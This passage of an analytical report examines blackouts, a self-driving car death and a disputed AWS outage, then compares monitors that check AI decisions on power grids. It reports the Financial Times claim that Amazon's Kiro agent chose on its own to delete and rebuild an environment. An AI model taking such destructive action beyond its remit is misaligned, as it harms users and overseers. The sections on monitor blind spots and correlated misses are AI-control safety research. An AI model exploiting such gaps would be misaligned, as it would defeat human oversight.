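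NERC listed nine causes of the blackout rather than singling out one of the many individual mistakes, and it included only factors without which the blackout would not have happened. Five concern awareness at FirstEnergy. The company could not detect an alarm failure, its support staff neither told the operators about it nor tested the restored system, and the operators had no other overview of the grid and no regular contingency analysis. A sixth cause is the company's failure to keep trees clear of its lines. The other three concern MISO and PJM, and include the missing link between line status and the state estimator.

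The operators' conduct appears within one of the nine. NERC calls them "complicit" because they took more than 90 minutes to suspect a fault, although scores of routine alarms would normally have appeared in that time. This criticism is partly fair, because it describes an error of omission and one operator dismissed AEP's call without investigating why it conflicted with his screens. But hindsight bias makes such calls stand out more than they did at the time, when each contradicted displays that the operators had no known reason to doubt.

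In its report, NERC also rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because people and organisations had made the decisions that left the failure undetected. Three months earlier, Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) had summarised the findings of the joint US-Canadian task force less carefully, naming "operator error", line maintenance and a lack of reactive power. "Operator" could mean the company or a person on shift, and either way the reader would not learn that the alarms had been silent for an hour and a half. A utility that acted on that summary might retrain its operators and keep the same software.

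NERC found that several companies had violated its operating policies, but those policies were voluntary and NERC had no power to punish anyone. The task force therefore recommended enforceable rules, which the United States had in place by the time of the next case.

### The US Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

This blackout began with an undisputed human mistake. Arizona Public Service (APS) had sent a technician to the North Gila substation to isolate a capacitor bank on a 500-kilovolt line that carries power from Arizona towards San Diego. He had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times before. An operator in the APS control room read him steps 6 to 16 of a written order, and he repeated each one and marked it on his copy before he started.

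After completing step 6, he wrote its completion time on the line for step 8 while arranging for a crew to help with a later step. When he looked at the sheet again, he continued from step 9. Step 8 would have routed the current around the capacitors. Because he had skipped it, the switch he was cranking open by hand began to arc. He could not close it again, so he stayed beneath the arcing line and kept cranking, hoping to break the arc. At 15:27:39 the arcs on two of the line's conductors met, and a protection relay correctly disconnected the line within 43 milliseconds.

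The readback confirmed that the technician understood the steps, but it took place before the work began. As FERC and NERC describe the procedure, nobody had a chance to notice a skipped step in time.

Still, the loss of this line should have been harmless. The N-1 rule exists for such events, and the line had disconnected several times before without a cascade, most recently two months earlier. This time the power moved onto the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a Californian utility, and two of its transformers rose to 130 percent of their normal rating. Their emergency rating was 110 percent, and IID had set their relays to disconnect them at 127 percent, which left little room between the two. Both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. IID's plan for losing them included starting extra turbines, the quickest of which take about ten minutes to reach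 full output.

A third transformer disconnected about four minutes later. A remedial action scheme then cut off a line and several generators that San Diego needed. IID had designed this scheme to protect another transformer from overload, but that transformer was carrying only 38 percent of its normal rating. San Diego drew more power from the north, which triggered another automatic scheme that cut the city's last connection. Within 11 minutes of the first disconnection, about 2.7 million customers had lost power. None of this automation used AI, and much of it worked as set, but the utilities had not properly studied how the settings would interact.

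Forty-four minutes before the line disconnected, IID's contingency analysis showed that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other enough to disconnect it. The software marked the result with a colour on a display that the operator had to open himself. It made no sound and showed no pop-up message, and he did not open the display.

An investigator could call this operator error too, but FERC and NERC saw no sign that IID would have acted earlier even if the operator had opened the display and seen the result. IID had received similar results on other days that summer and had always planned to react after losing the first transformer.

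Other control rooms also had gaps. APS had a state estimator and contingency analysis, but neither was operational, so its operators relied on a manual of cases studied in advance. They told others that the line would be back within minutes, but they could not see that the alternating voltages at its two ends had drifted too far out of step to reconnect it safely. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the reliability coordinator for the whole western grid, had four operators on duty in two offices. As alarms and phone calls increased, the operator responsible for studies left that work to help answer the phones. WECC issued no instructions during the event.

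FERC and NERC found the main causes in operations planning and real-time awareness of conditions, and treated the technician's mistake as the start of the event. Retraining the technician would make that mistake less likely, but a lightning strike on the same line under the same conditions could have caused the same blackout.

In line with the wider finding, the penalties were spread across several organisations. APS, which employed the technician, paid $3.25 million, according to NERC's *FERC Approves First Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case* (2014). NERC's *FERC Approves Second Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case* (2014) gives IID's penalty as $12 million, and Utility Dive reports $6 million for the company that runs most of California's grid. WECC agreed to $16 million without admitting or denying violations. FERC (2015) puts the total for the four penalised organisations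 other than WECC at more than $21 million, so APS's share of all the penalties was less than a tenth. Much of the money went to grid improvements instead of to the government.

### The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control. A test driver sat behind the wheel and had been on the road for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This is the first of the five cases to involve AI.

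The car's radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But the system did not recognise her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its braking function was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). KQED's *Safety Agency* reports that the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but the car did not slow down.

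The car had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but METRO Magazine reports that both were inactive while Uber's system was driving. Uber relied on an attentive person to step in when the system failed. This is similar to a grid company switching off a protection relay and asking an operator to watch for faults and open the breaker by hand. An alert 1.3 seconds before impact would have helped little, since a surprised driver can need that long just to reach the brake. An alert at first detection might have been in time.

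The NTSB found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to monitor the surroundings and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Laing reports in the *Detroit News* that the board also named three shortcomings at Uber as contributing factors, including an inadequate safety culture.

Of the four official findings, this one comes closest to "operator error", and the label is partly deserved. The test driver's task was to watch the road, she had a working brake pedal, and the NTSB notes that the road was dry and lit by street lamps. She had more control than most of the people Elish describes as moral crumple zones. It is unclear how other test drivers would have behaved. If Bainbridge is right that people cannot watch an uneventful process for long, some would probably have looked away too, though that does not excuse looking at a phone.

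The form of the finding also affects how people read it. The NTSB distinguishes a probable cause from contributing factors, so reporters can quote the first in a headline and leave out the rest. NERC's method for the 2003 blackout would give equal rank to anything without which the accident would not have happened. If Volvo's braking system would have stopped or slowed the car in time, its deactivation would rank equally with the driver's inattention. A reader who learned only about the driver's inattention would miss the braking system's possible role, and would also miss that Uber could have checked whether its drivers were watching. The Nation (Thailand) reports that the NTSB recommended that federal officials examine whether test plans include adequate monitoring of driver attention.

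The criminal case was against the driver, whom prosecutors first charged with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. A criminal court decides only whether a person broke the law, so its judgment should not replace the investigation's findings on why the accident happened.

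### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal and briefly affected a small area of south-west France. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, published an expert panel's final report on the blackout in March 2026. The panel's 49 members included experts from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its chairs came from two grid companies that the blackout had not affected.

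According to ENTSO-E (2026), many factors interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing practices in voltage regulation, rapid reductions in power plants' output, generator disconnections in Spain, and uneven capabilities for stabilising the grid. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel considered the system's inability to control excessive voltage a key factor.

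Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that supports voltage but delivers no energy to customers. Too much of it raises the voltage, and generators and other equipment can absorb the excess. If the voltage rises too far, automatic protection disconnects generators to prevent damage. A disconnected generator can no longer absorb reactive power, so the voltage may rise further and more generators may disconnect. Each protective device can work as its owner intended while the grid as a whole becomes less stable, much as in the Southwest in 2011. These devices, like the relays in the Southwest, are conventional automation, and ENTSO-E's list of causes contains no AI system.

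It is harder to establish what the operators could have known. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the grid had too few phasor measurement units for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes. If experts could not reconstruct them with months to work, the operators could hardly have had a complete picture at the time. Someone looking for operator error could still blame the last switching action before the collapse, but that would hide the gaps in voltage control, which rules and equipment had created long before the operators' shifts began.

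The panel's work does not settle who is liable. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025) quotes the panel's earlier factual report as stating that it was not meant to allocate liability or responsibility and did not prejudge any enforcement by the authorities. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing, gives the final report's purpose as technical analysis, learning and better coordination.

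This separation makes it easier to list every factor, but it does little to settle a dispute among the parties. A grid company arranges voltage control and chooses the plants that provide it. Generating companies decide how well their plants follow the voltage rules and, within limits, when protection disconnects them. Governments and regulators write the rules. The panel's list includes factors related to all of these duties, so a grid company could point to the generators' disconnections, a generating company to the gaps in voltage control, and a government to both. Settling the dispute would require a finding, backed by evidence, about who broke which rule.

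The blackout also raised public doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its planned closure of nuclear plants, though the government and some experts denied that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout, The Citizen reports. "Renewables" can become a label much like "operator error", because it names something visible and leaves out the specific decisions about voltage that the panel describes. The phrase "perfect storm" has a similar weakness, since it suggests bad luck even though people chose the rules and settings. The 21 recommendations in the 472-page report are a better guide to what should change than either phrase.

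### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other organisations. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* linked a December 2025 interruption at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's AI agent for writing and changing software. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the incident. In its account, as summarised in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro decided by itself to delete and rebuild the software environment it was working on.

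Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It also called the matter "user error, not AI error", as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The table shows where the two accounts differ.

| Point | *Financial Times*, as other outlets report it | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" one, to a single cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Changes that Kiro made | A misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set the access permissions wrongly |
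| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and rebuild the environment | Not stated |
| Other incidents | At least two in recent months | The claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false" |

Amazon denies that AI was the cause but does not deny that Kiro made the change, so the two accounts of the cause could both be right. A narrower permission would have prevented the interruption and, if the newspaper's version is accurate, so would a different choice by the agent. Amazon argues that the same fault could have arisen with any tool or with a manual change. That is true of the permission, but Amazon does not address whether an engineer with the same permission would have deleted the environment.

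A company spokesperson also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action and that users decide which actions it may take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If that default worked, there are two likely explanations. Someone may have approved the harmful change, as a grid operator might approve a bad switching schedule, which raises the question of what that person could see when approving it. Or someone may have set Kiro to act without asking, which would resemble active control without human approval and raises the question of who allowed the setting. "User error" covers both, so it gives another company little idea of what to fix.

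Afterwards Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review, which requires a second person to approve access to production (the live systems customers use). Correcting the one wrong permission would have been enough if that had been the whole problem. Peer review guards against a wider class of mistakes, whether a person or an AI proposes the change. The company says it learns from every incident, however small, so the new rule is not an admission that Kiro was at fault. It does suggest that one person's access could previously cause harm without a colleague's check.

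Neither account comes from an independent investigator. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in its reputation, and the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. An OECD-hosted incident database classes the event as an AI system malfunction, but its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a notice that entries are not the OECD's official view. Most of the open questions could be answered with Kiro's action logs, its permission settings and the record of any approval, which Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have.

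### Which cases involved AI

AI was driving the car in Tempe, and an AI agent reportedly made the change at AWS, although Amazon disputes that the AI was the cause. The 2003 and 2011 grid failures involved conventional software, relays and remedial action schemes. ENTSO-E's summary of the causes of the Iberian blackout likewise lists electrical conditions, equipment and operating practices.

None of the official findings on these three blackouts attributes any part of the event to an AI system. An authority may have made such a finding about another outage by December 2026. Small outages seldom lead to a public report, and a database that sorts causes into human, equipment and other would not show that an operator had been following an AI's advice. The lack of an AI finding is also weak evidence that AI is safe for this work, because AI still had little direct control over transmission equipment.

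| Incident | Trigger | Missing safeguard | Official cause | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 (conventional automation) | Three lines touched trees while the alarm software was frozen | A way to detect the alarm failure; a working state estimator at MISO | Nine causes: poor awareness at FirstEnergy, overgrown trees, weak support from coordinators | About 50 million people; NERC had no power to fine the companies |
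| US Southwest, 2011 (conventional automation) | A technician skipped a switching step and a line disconnected | Operation that met the N-1 rule; an audible warning at IID | Weak operations planning and poor awareness in real time | More than 5 million people; five organisations with penalties of more than $37 million |
| Tempe, 2018 (AI) | The automated car did not brake for a pedestrian | Active emergency braking; monitoring of the driver's attention | The test driver's failure to monitor, with shortcomings at Uber contributing | The pedestrian, who died; the test driver, with three years' probation |
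| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (conventional automation) | Oscillations, excessive voltage and disconnecting generators | Adequate control of voltage | Many interacting factors | Electricity users in both countries; the panel's factual report allocated no liability |
| AWS, 2025 (AI agent, role disputed) | A change made with wrongly set permissions | Peer review before access to live systems | No independent finding; Amazon names user error | Users of one service in one region; Amazon reports no customer inquiries |

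## Ways to have a second system check an AI's decisions

After its December 2025 interruption, Amazon required a second person to approve changes to live systems. A control room cannot always do the same, because software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them. At the three minutes per check assumed earlier, an operator can check ten recommendations in half an hour. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki's presentation on the eGridGPT assistant, lists 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes as a use for the tool.

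Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French transmission company RTE raised this concern before eGridGPT, in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020). They explained that operators mostly explore solutions by hand and then confirm them in a simulator. They argued that supervising everything on dozens of screens could no longer scale as decisions became more numerous and interdependent.

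A monitor could do the routine checking and leave the doubtful cases to the operator. The table compares five designs. In the first, the primary AI checks itself, so it is a monitor only in a loose sense.

| Design | Reads | Computes | May do | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | The primary AI's own inputs and plans | Whether the AI expects its plan to work | Warn | Mistakes about which the AI is confident |
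| Input check | The data that go into the AI | How far they lie from the training data | Warn, or withhold the AI's advice | Wrong data that look normal; bad decisions based on good data |
| Physics check | The proposed action and the estimated state of the grid | Flows and voltages after the action, N-0 and N-1 | Warn or block | Errors in the estimate or the grid model |
| Runtime assurance (Simplex) | The state of the grid and the AI's action, in every control period | Whether a fallback controller could still recover the grid after the next step | Take control | Errors in the measurements; dangers its model leaves out |
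| Second learned model | The plan, the reasons given for it, logs and notes | A judgment on whether they fit together | Warn, and sometimes block | Facts missing from the records; errors it shares with the first model |

### One wrong breaker status

An invented case shows how the designs differ. A substation has two busbars, and the coupler between them is closed. Line 1, on the first busbar, carries 104 megawatts, which is 4 above its continuous limit. The primary AI proposes opening the coupler to split the substation. Lines 2 and 3, which each have the same limit as line 1, would then be the only supply to the second busbar, where customers draw 112 megawatts. The AI predicts 88 megawatts on line 1, 78 on line 2 and 34 on line 3.

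The displays show line 3's breaker as closed, but a maintenance crew opened it an hour ago and the control room never received the new status. Line 3's meter reads zero, which looks normal because the line would carry almost nothing while the coupler is closed, even if it were connected. Once the coupler opens, line 2 has to carry all 112 megawatts, and its emergency rating allows 115 megawatts for only 15 minutes. The operator would have replaced one overload with a worse one, and if line 2 then disconnected, every customer on the second busbar would lose power.

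### The AI reports its own low confidence

An AI can attach a confidence figure to each recommendation or send an alarm only when its confidence is low. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested the alarm in one of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Teams built AI agents to run a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. The agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching and similar actions, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An agent could also raise an alarm and name the area in trouble.

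To discourage constant alarms, the organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three. An agent that used all three points had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. The ideal was 35 minutes, which would give an operator time to study the problem.

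The two best agents each kept the grid running to the end in 16 scenarios and failed in eight. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its failures, and the runner-up did so in four of its eight. Most of the invalid alarms came too late, often just after the loss of a high-voltage line.

The winner's "low confidence" meant that the agent had searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and found none. It then raised an alarm. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a similar account. Such an alarm is useful when the AI can't find a solution, but it doesn't go off when the AI finds a wrong one.

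Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule with two other agents, raising an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with an agent that could solve many problems. When they added a simulation of what would happen if the opponent disconnected further lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The improvement was smaller with the more capable agent because it had already dealt with the easy problems, and its remaining failures had more complicated causes. An alarm rule may therefore work less well after a utility replaces its AI with a better one.

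No human operator took part in these tests. The idea is still being developed. AI4REALNET (2026), a presentation by a European research project, lists an alarm function as part of the project's AI assistant for grids.

In the busbar case, the AI raises no alarm because, according to its data, it has found an action that brings every line within its limit.

### Checking the inputs against the training data

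A learned model is least dependable on data unlike those it learned from. An input check looks for such data before the AI's advice reaches the operator. One common measure is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in the training data, and S describes how much the readings vary and how closely they move together. If two parallel lines normally carry similar loads, 90 megawatts on one and 20 on the other might each be ordinary values, but the combination would give a large d. Above a chosen threshold, the monitor warns the operator or withholds the advice. This measure works best when the training data form a single cluster, so a grid with very different summer and winter patterns would need a more elaborate version.

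CISA recommends checks on an AI's outputs. In its example, an AI predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and a statistical test flags predictions that differ sharply from the usual ones. The agency also advises companies to set safe operating bounds to detect drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data.

*Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*, a recent Sandia Lab News article on cyberattacks, describes a system that detects and locates threats to the grid, including attacks on its equipment. The researchers found that small anomalies could stay within normal ranges, where conventional AI had trouble detecting them. They spent two months preparing data by hand to reach 85 percent accuracy. Using a language model instead cut the preparation to a couple of hours and raised accuracy to 95 percent.

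That result is promising, but the accuracy figure does not separate missed threats from false alarms. The language model can also invent or misread data, and the team has not yet solved this problem or tested the system with a utility.

An input check would probably not flag the busbar case, because a line with no flow is common. A simple rule would more easily catch the opposite error, where power flows through a line whose breakers appear open. Checking the age of each status report would help only a little here, since a breaker may stay in one position for months during normal operation.

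### Simulating the action first

A physics check applies the proposed action to a model of the grid and calculates the result. It accepts action *a* only if

|Fₗ(a, k)| ≤ Lₗ(k) for every line *l* and every case *k*

The check covers the intact grid and the loss of each single component. In each case, it compares the flow on each line, Fₗ, with the line's limit, Lₗ, which may be the higher emergency rating after a loss. A full check also tests voltages. The result does not depend on how the AI arrived at its proposal or how persuasive its explanation is, and engineers do not have to redesign the check when they change the AI.

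eGridGPT's digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that follows live data, is meant to work in this way. Choi and colleagues propose using it to validate the AI's response before the operator receives options for action. Control rooms have had simulation software since the 1970s, so the novelty lies mostly in running it automatically and often. At Kroposki's figure of 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, each takes less than two seconds. He still presents the question of how to validate the AI's performance as open.

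In the busbar case, the check approves the split, which is a *miss*, an unsafe action that the monitor lets through. The check calculates the same 88, 78 and 34 megawatts as the AI. It then tests the loss of line 3, finds 112 megawatts on line 2, and accepts this because the emergency rating is 115. But line 3 is already disconnected, so the split immediately puts 112 megawatts on line 2, which the check treated as a possible later event.

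The N-1 test still helps. Because the plan had to withstand the loss of line 3, the operator faces an overload that line 2 can carry for 15 minutes. A check of only the intact grid might have approved a plan that put far more power on line 2. A utility could also repeat the calculation with each doubtful breaker status reversed, applying the continuous limits instead of the emergency ones. That version would reject the split, but it would require many more calculations and would probably reject some plans needlessly.

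### Runtime assurance and the fallback controller

The designs described so far suit an AI that recommends one action at a time. An AI that controls equipment directly might adjust batteries or voltages many times a minute, so it needs a monitor that keeps pace. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors that pass a controller's commands through unchanged unless safety requires a different one. In the Simplex design, a decision module switches between the primary AI and a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified.

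The module must act before the grid reaches a limit, because the fallback controller needs time to work. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller can take over from that state and keep the system safe from then on. A state can be unrecoverable even while a line is within its limit, if the flow is rising too fast for the fallback controller to stop it before the line exceeds that limit.

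Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, give the switching condition in a precise form. The fallback controller takes over if

Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅  or  Reach₌η(x, u) ⊄ R

Here x is the current state, u is the action the AI proposes and η is the control period, the time until the next check. U is the set of unsafe states and R the set of recoverable ones. The first part is true if the action could lead to an unsafe state before the next check. The second is true if the grid could be in an unrecoverable state at that check. If both are false, the AI may act, since the fallback controller will still be able to take over one period later.

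Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, the module checks the flow once a minute, and the AI's action raises the flow by 5 megawatts a minute. The fallback controller needs two minutes to stop the rise, and the flow increases by another 10 megawatts in that time, so the highest recoverable flow is 90 megawatts. At 84 megawatts the AI may continue, because the flow will be only 89 at the next check. At 87 the fallback controller has to take over at once, even though the line is still 13 megawatts below its limit, because the flow would otherwise reach 92 by the next check.

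Calculating every state that the grid could reach is slow. Damare and colleagues instead use a *barrier certificate*, a function h(x) that is positive only in recoverable states. The module estimates its value one period ahead, subtracts the largest possible error λ, and switches if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

It also switches when the state is so near the edge of the normal operating range that the error bound may not hold.

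They tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which converts their output to alternating current. The fallback was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. To test the switch to the fallback, they replaced the neural network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 0.4921 kilovolts on average, below the safety limit of 0.4944. It switched about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the faulty controller would have crossed the limit.

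The trained network never triggered a switch in its performance runs. In the simplest arrangement, it settled the voltage in about 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the droop controller. The better controller could therefore run the microgrid nearly all the time, with the verified one in reserve.

Finding the recoverable region would be much harder for a transmission grid, which has thousands of connected elements. Hobbs and colleagues note that the usual methods do not scale well to complex systems. These methods may also find a region much smaller than the true one, which makes the fallback controller take over too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points to a similar weakness in fast checks that look only one control period ahead.

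Another approach tests the fallback controller's planned commands during operation instead of proving in advance that the controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applied this to groups of F-16 aircraft with neural controllers. The controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. Any such proof depends on a model of the system, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real system departs far enough from that model.

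In the busbar case, the decision module would at first allow the split, for the same reason as the physics check. Seconds later, line 2's meter would show 112 megawatts instead of 78. The next check would use the new reading and hand control to the fallback controller, which could simply close the coupler again. Line 1 would return to 104 megawatts, and the operator could look for another remedy. This works only if the voltages on the two busbars still match closely enough to reconnect them. In the 2011 Southwest blackout, operators could not tell whether the voltages matched closely enough to reconnect their line. The module would also fail to prevent the overload, but it would shorten it from minutes to seconds.

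### A second learned model as reviewer

The other designs use numbers and breaker positions, but a language model can also read switching orders, maintenance notes and the primary AI's written reasons. Choi and colleagues include such a reviewer in a case study on reducing demand at peak hours. One AI agent proposes a plan, another tries to increase customers' savings, and a third rejects changes that would make customers too uncomfortable. A "critical evaluation agent" then looks for flaws, and a fifth agent summarises the discussion for the next round. The agents agreed on a plan that met the consumption limit. Choi and colleagues do not count the flaws the reviewer found or missed, so the case study shows how to arrange a review but not how well it works.

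The reviewing system also needs a record it can check. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes AI agents that would run simulation studies for transmission companies, and lists traceable steps and human oversight among the requirements. A second model could use the record of those steps to compare the primary AI's summary with the simulation results. The paper presents a first piece of software and a research agenda, not results from a control room. For AI that changes grid connections, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) similarly calls for recommendations that operators can audit.

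Another limit is the reviewing system's knowledge of power grids. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports that leading language models did poorly when the Electric Power Research Institute tested them on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on the difficult open-ended questions. Newer models may do better, but a utility would have to test the model it wants to use as a reviewer.

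This design has the best chance of catching the wrong breaker status before the switching. If the maintenance crew's log shows that they opened line 3's breaker but not that they closed it, a language model could detect the conflict with the display. This works only if the crew logged the opening and the software passes the entry to the model. The model could also miss the entry, invent one, or accept the plan because it makes the same mistakes as the primary AI. Its most useful output would be a specific question, such as whether line 3 is really connected, which the operator could settle by phoning the substation.

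### Evidence from aircraft and grids

The clearest success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 fighter since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot could not respond to the cockpit's voice warnings, first about his altitude and then to pull up, or to his instructor's three radio calls. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

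The primary controller here was a person, but runtime assurance works the same way when it is an AI. The rescue allows an unusually direct comparison between warnings and automatic takeover, because both happened in the same dive and only the takeover could help an unconscious pilot. A single rescue is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The aircraft system also had an easier task than a grid monitor would. It had to prevent one kind of accident, and rolling level and pulling up is a good response to most dives towards the ground. A grid has no single action that is safe in most emergencies. For example, opening a breaker to protect one line may overload another.

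The evidence on power grids from 2025 and 2026 still comes from development and testing. The Sandia team wants to take its threat detector to a utility but has not yet done so. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has a full-scale test grid where researchers can study how AI-enhanced control affects utility-scale equipment. This is more realistic than a computer simulation, but it puts no customers at risk and so does not show how a monitor performs in daily operation. None of these projects reports a trial of a monitor overseeing an AI on a live grid, although a utility could have run one without publishing it.

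The closest example in use is the AC recalculation at the end of each GridOptions run, but TenneT's evaluation did not measure how many errors this recalculation catches.

### Warning, blocking and taking over

A warning leaves the decision with the operator, who may have information the monitor lacks, but it is useful only if the operator has time to respond. In the busbar case, if line 1 carried 90 megawatts before rising to 104, the heating formula from the earlier overload example gives about 20 minutes before the line reaches its temperature limit. A call to the substation would take only a few minutes. In a cascade, the same warning would come too late for the operator to act on it.

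Blocking does not require a quick human response, but it assumes that doing nothing is safer than the proposed action. If a monitor blocks the split, line 1 is still overloaded and someone has to find another solution within the same 20 minutes. A block therefore works best when the monitor also gives a reason and an alternative, such as redispatch. A mistaken block could do real harm if the rejected action was the only one fast enough.

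Taking over is the only one of these responses that supplies its own action. It requires a fallback controller tested for the conditions in which it will take charge, and a rule for returning control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently. Their version retrains the AI after a failure and can hand control back to it. Damare and colleagues return control once the safety margin looks likely to last for several periods, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating.

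Hobbs and colleagues call a takeover "latched" if it continues until a set release condition is met, and "unlatched" if the primary controller resumes as soon as the system is back in a safe state. A latched takeover seems better suited to transmission switching, with the operator's approval as the release condition. In the busbar case, if the AI resumed as soon as the coupler closed, it would still have the wrong breaker status and would probably propose the same split again. For an inverter that needs corrections every few milliseconds, though, waiting for a person would lose most of the AI's benefit.

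A monitor's authority should depend on what engineers can verify about it. A language model that reads maintenance logs can reasonably prompt the operator to confirm a breaker's position, but it should not open or close the breaker itself because its judgment is too hard to verify. It is more reasonable to let a physics check block a plan that breaks the N-1 rule, provided the operator can see which line and which loss caused the rejection. CISA's recommended procedures for bypassing a failed AI would also need to cover the monitor, because an operator who relies on it must know what to do when it stops working.

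## When the AI and its monitor make the same mistakes

Suppose a utility's tests show that its primary AI proposes an unsafe action in 1 percent of cases and that its monitor misses 10 percent of unsafe actions. If the two fail independently, the monitor will also miss 10 percent of this AI's unsafe actions, so they will reach the grid in 0.1 percent of cases, a tenth of the rate without the monitor. The rate will be higher than 0.1 percent if the cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead the monitor.

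### The cost of a small correlation

For two systems that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail in the same case is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. Here p₂ has to be the monitor's miss rate on unsafe actions in general, such as a set that engineers prepared by hand, and not its miss rate on the AI's own errors. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.10, the square root is about 0.03. A ρ of 0.17 therefore adds about 0.5 percentage points, and 0.6 percent of cases get through instead of 0.1 percent.

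A correlation of 0.17, which would count as weak in many fields, means here that the monitor misses about 60 percent of the unsafe actions this AI proposes, although it misses only 10 percent in general. The monitor still makes the system safer, but it stops less than half of the AI's unsafe actions. The largest possible ρ in this example is about 0.30, because the AI and the monitor cannot fail together more often than the AI fails. At that value the monitor would catch none of the AI's errors.

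This upper limit depends on the two failure rates, so a correlation measured elsewhere cannot simply be reused in the formula. A ratio may be easier to use. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI that writes and checks software, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the first system's errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the example above gives about 6. The same test applies to people. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

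### Why some cases are hard for everyone

Two systems can fail together even if the teams that built them never exchanged a word. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the standard explanation, which starts from the fact that cases differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on case x. Two separately built programs then both fail on that case with probability θ(x)², and the average over all cases is

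P(both) = E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var(θ)

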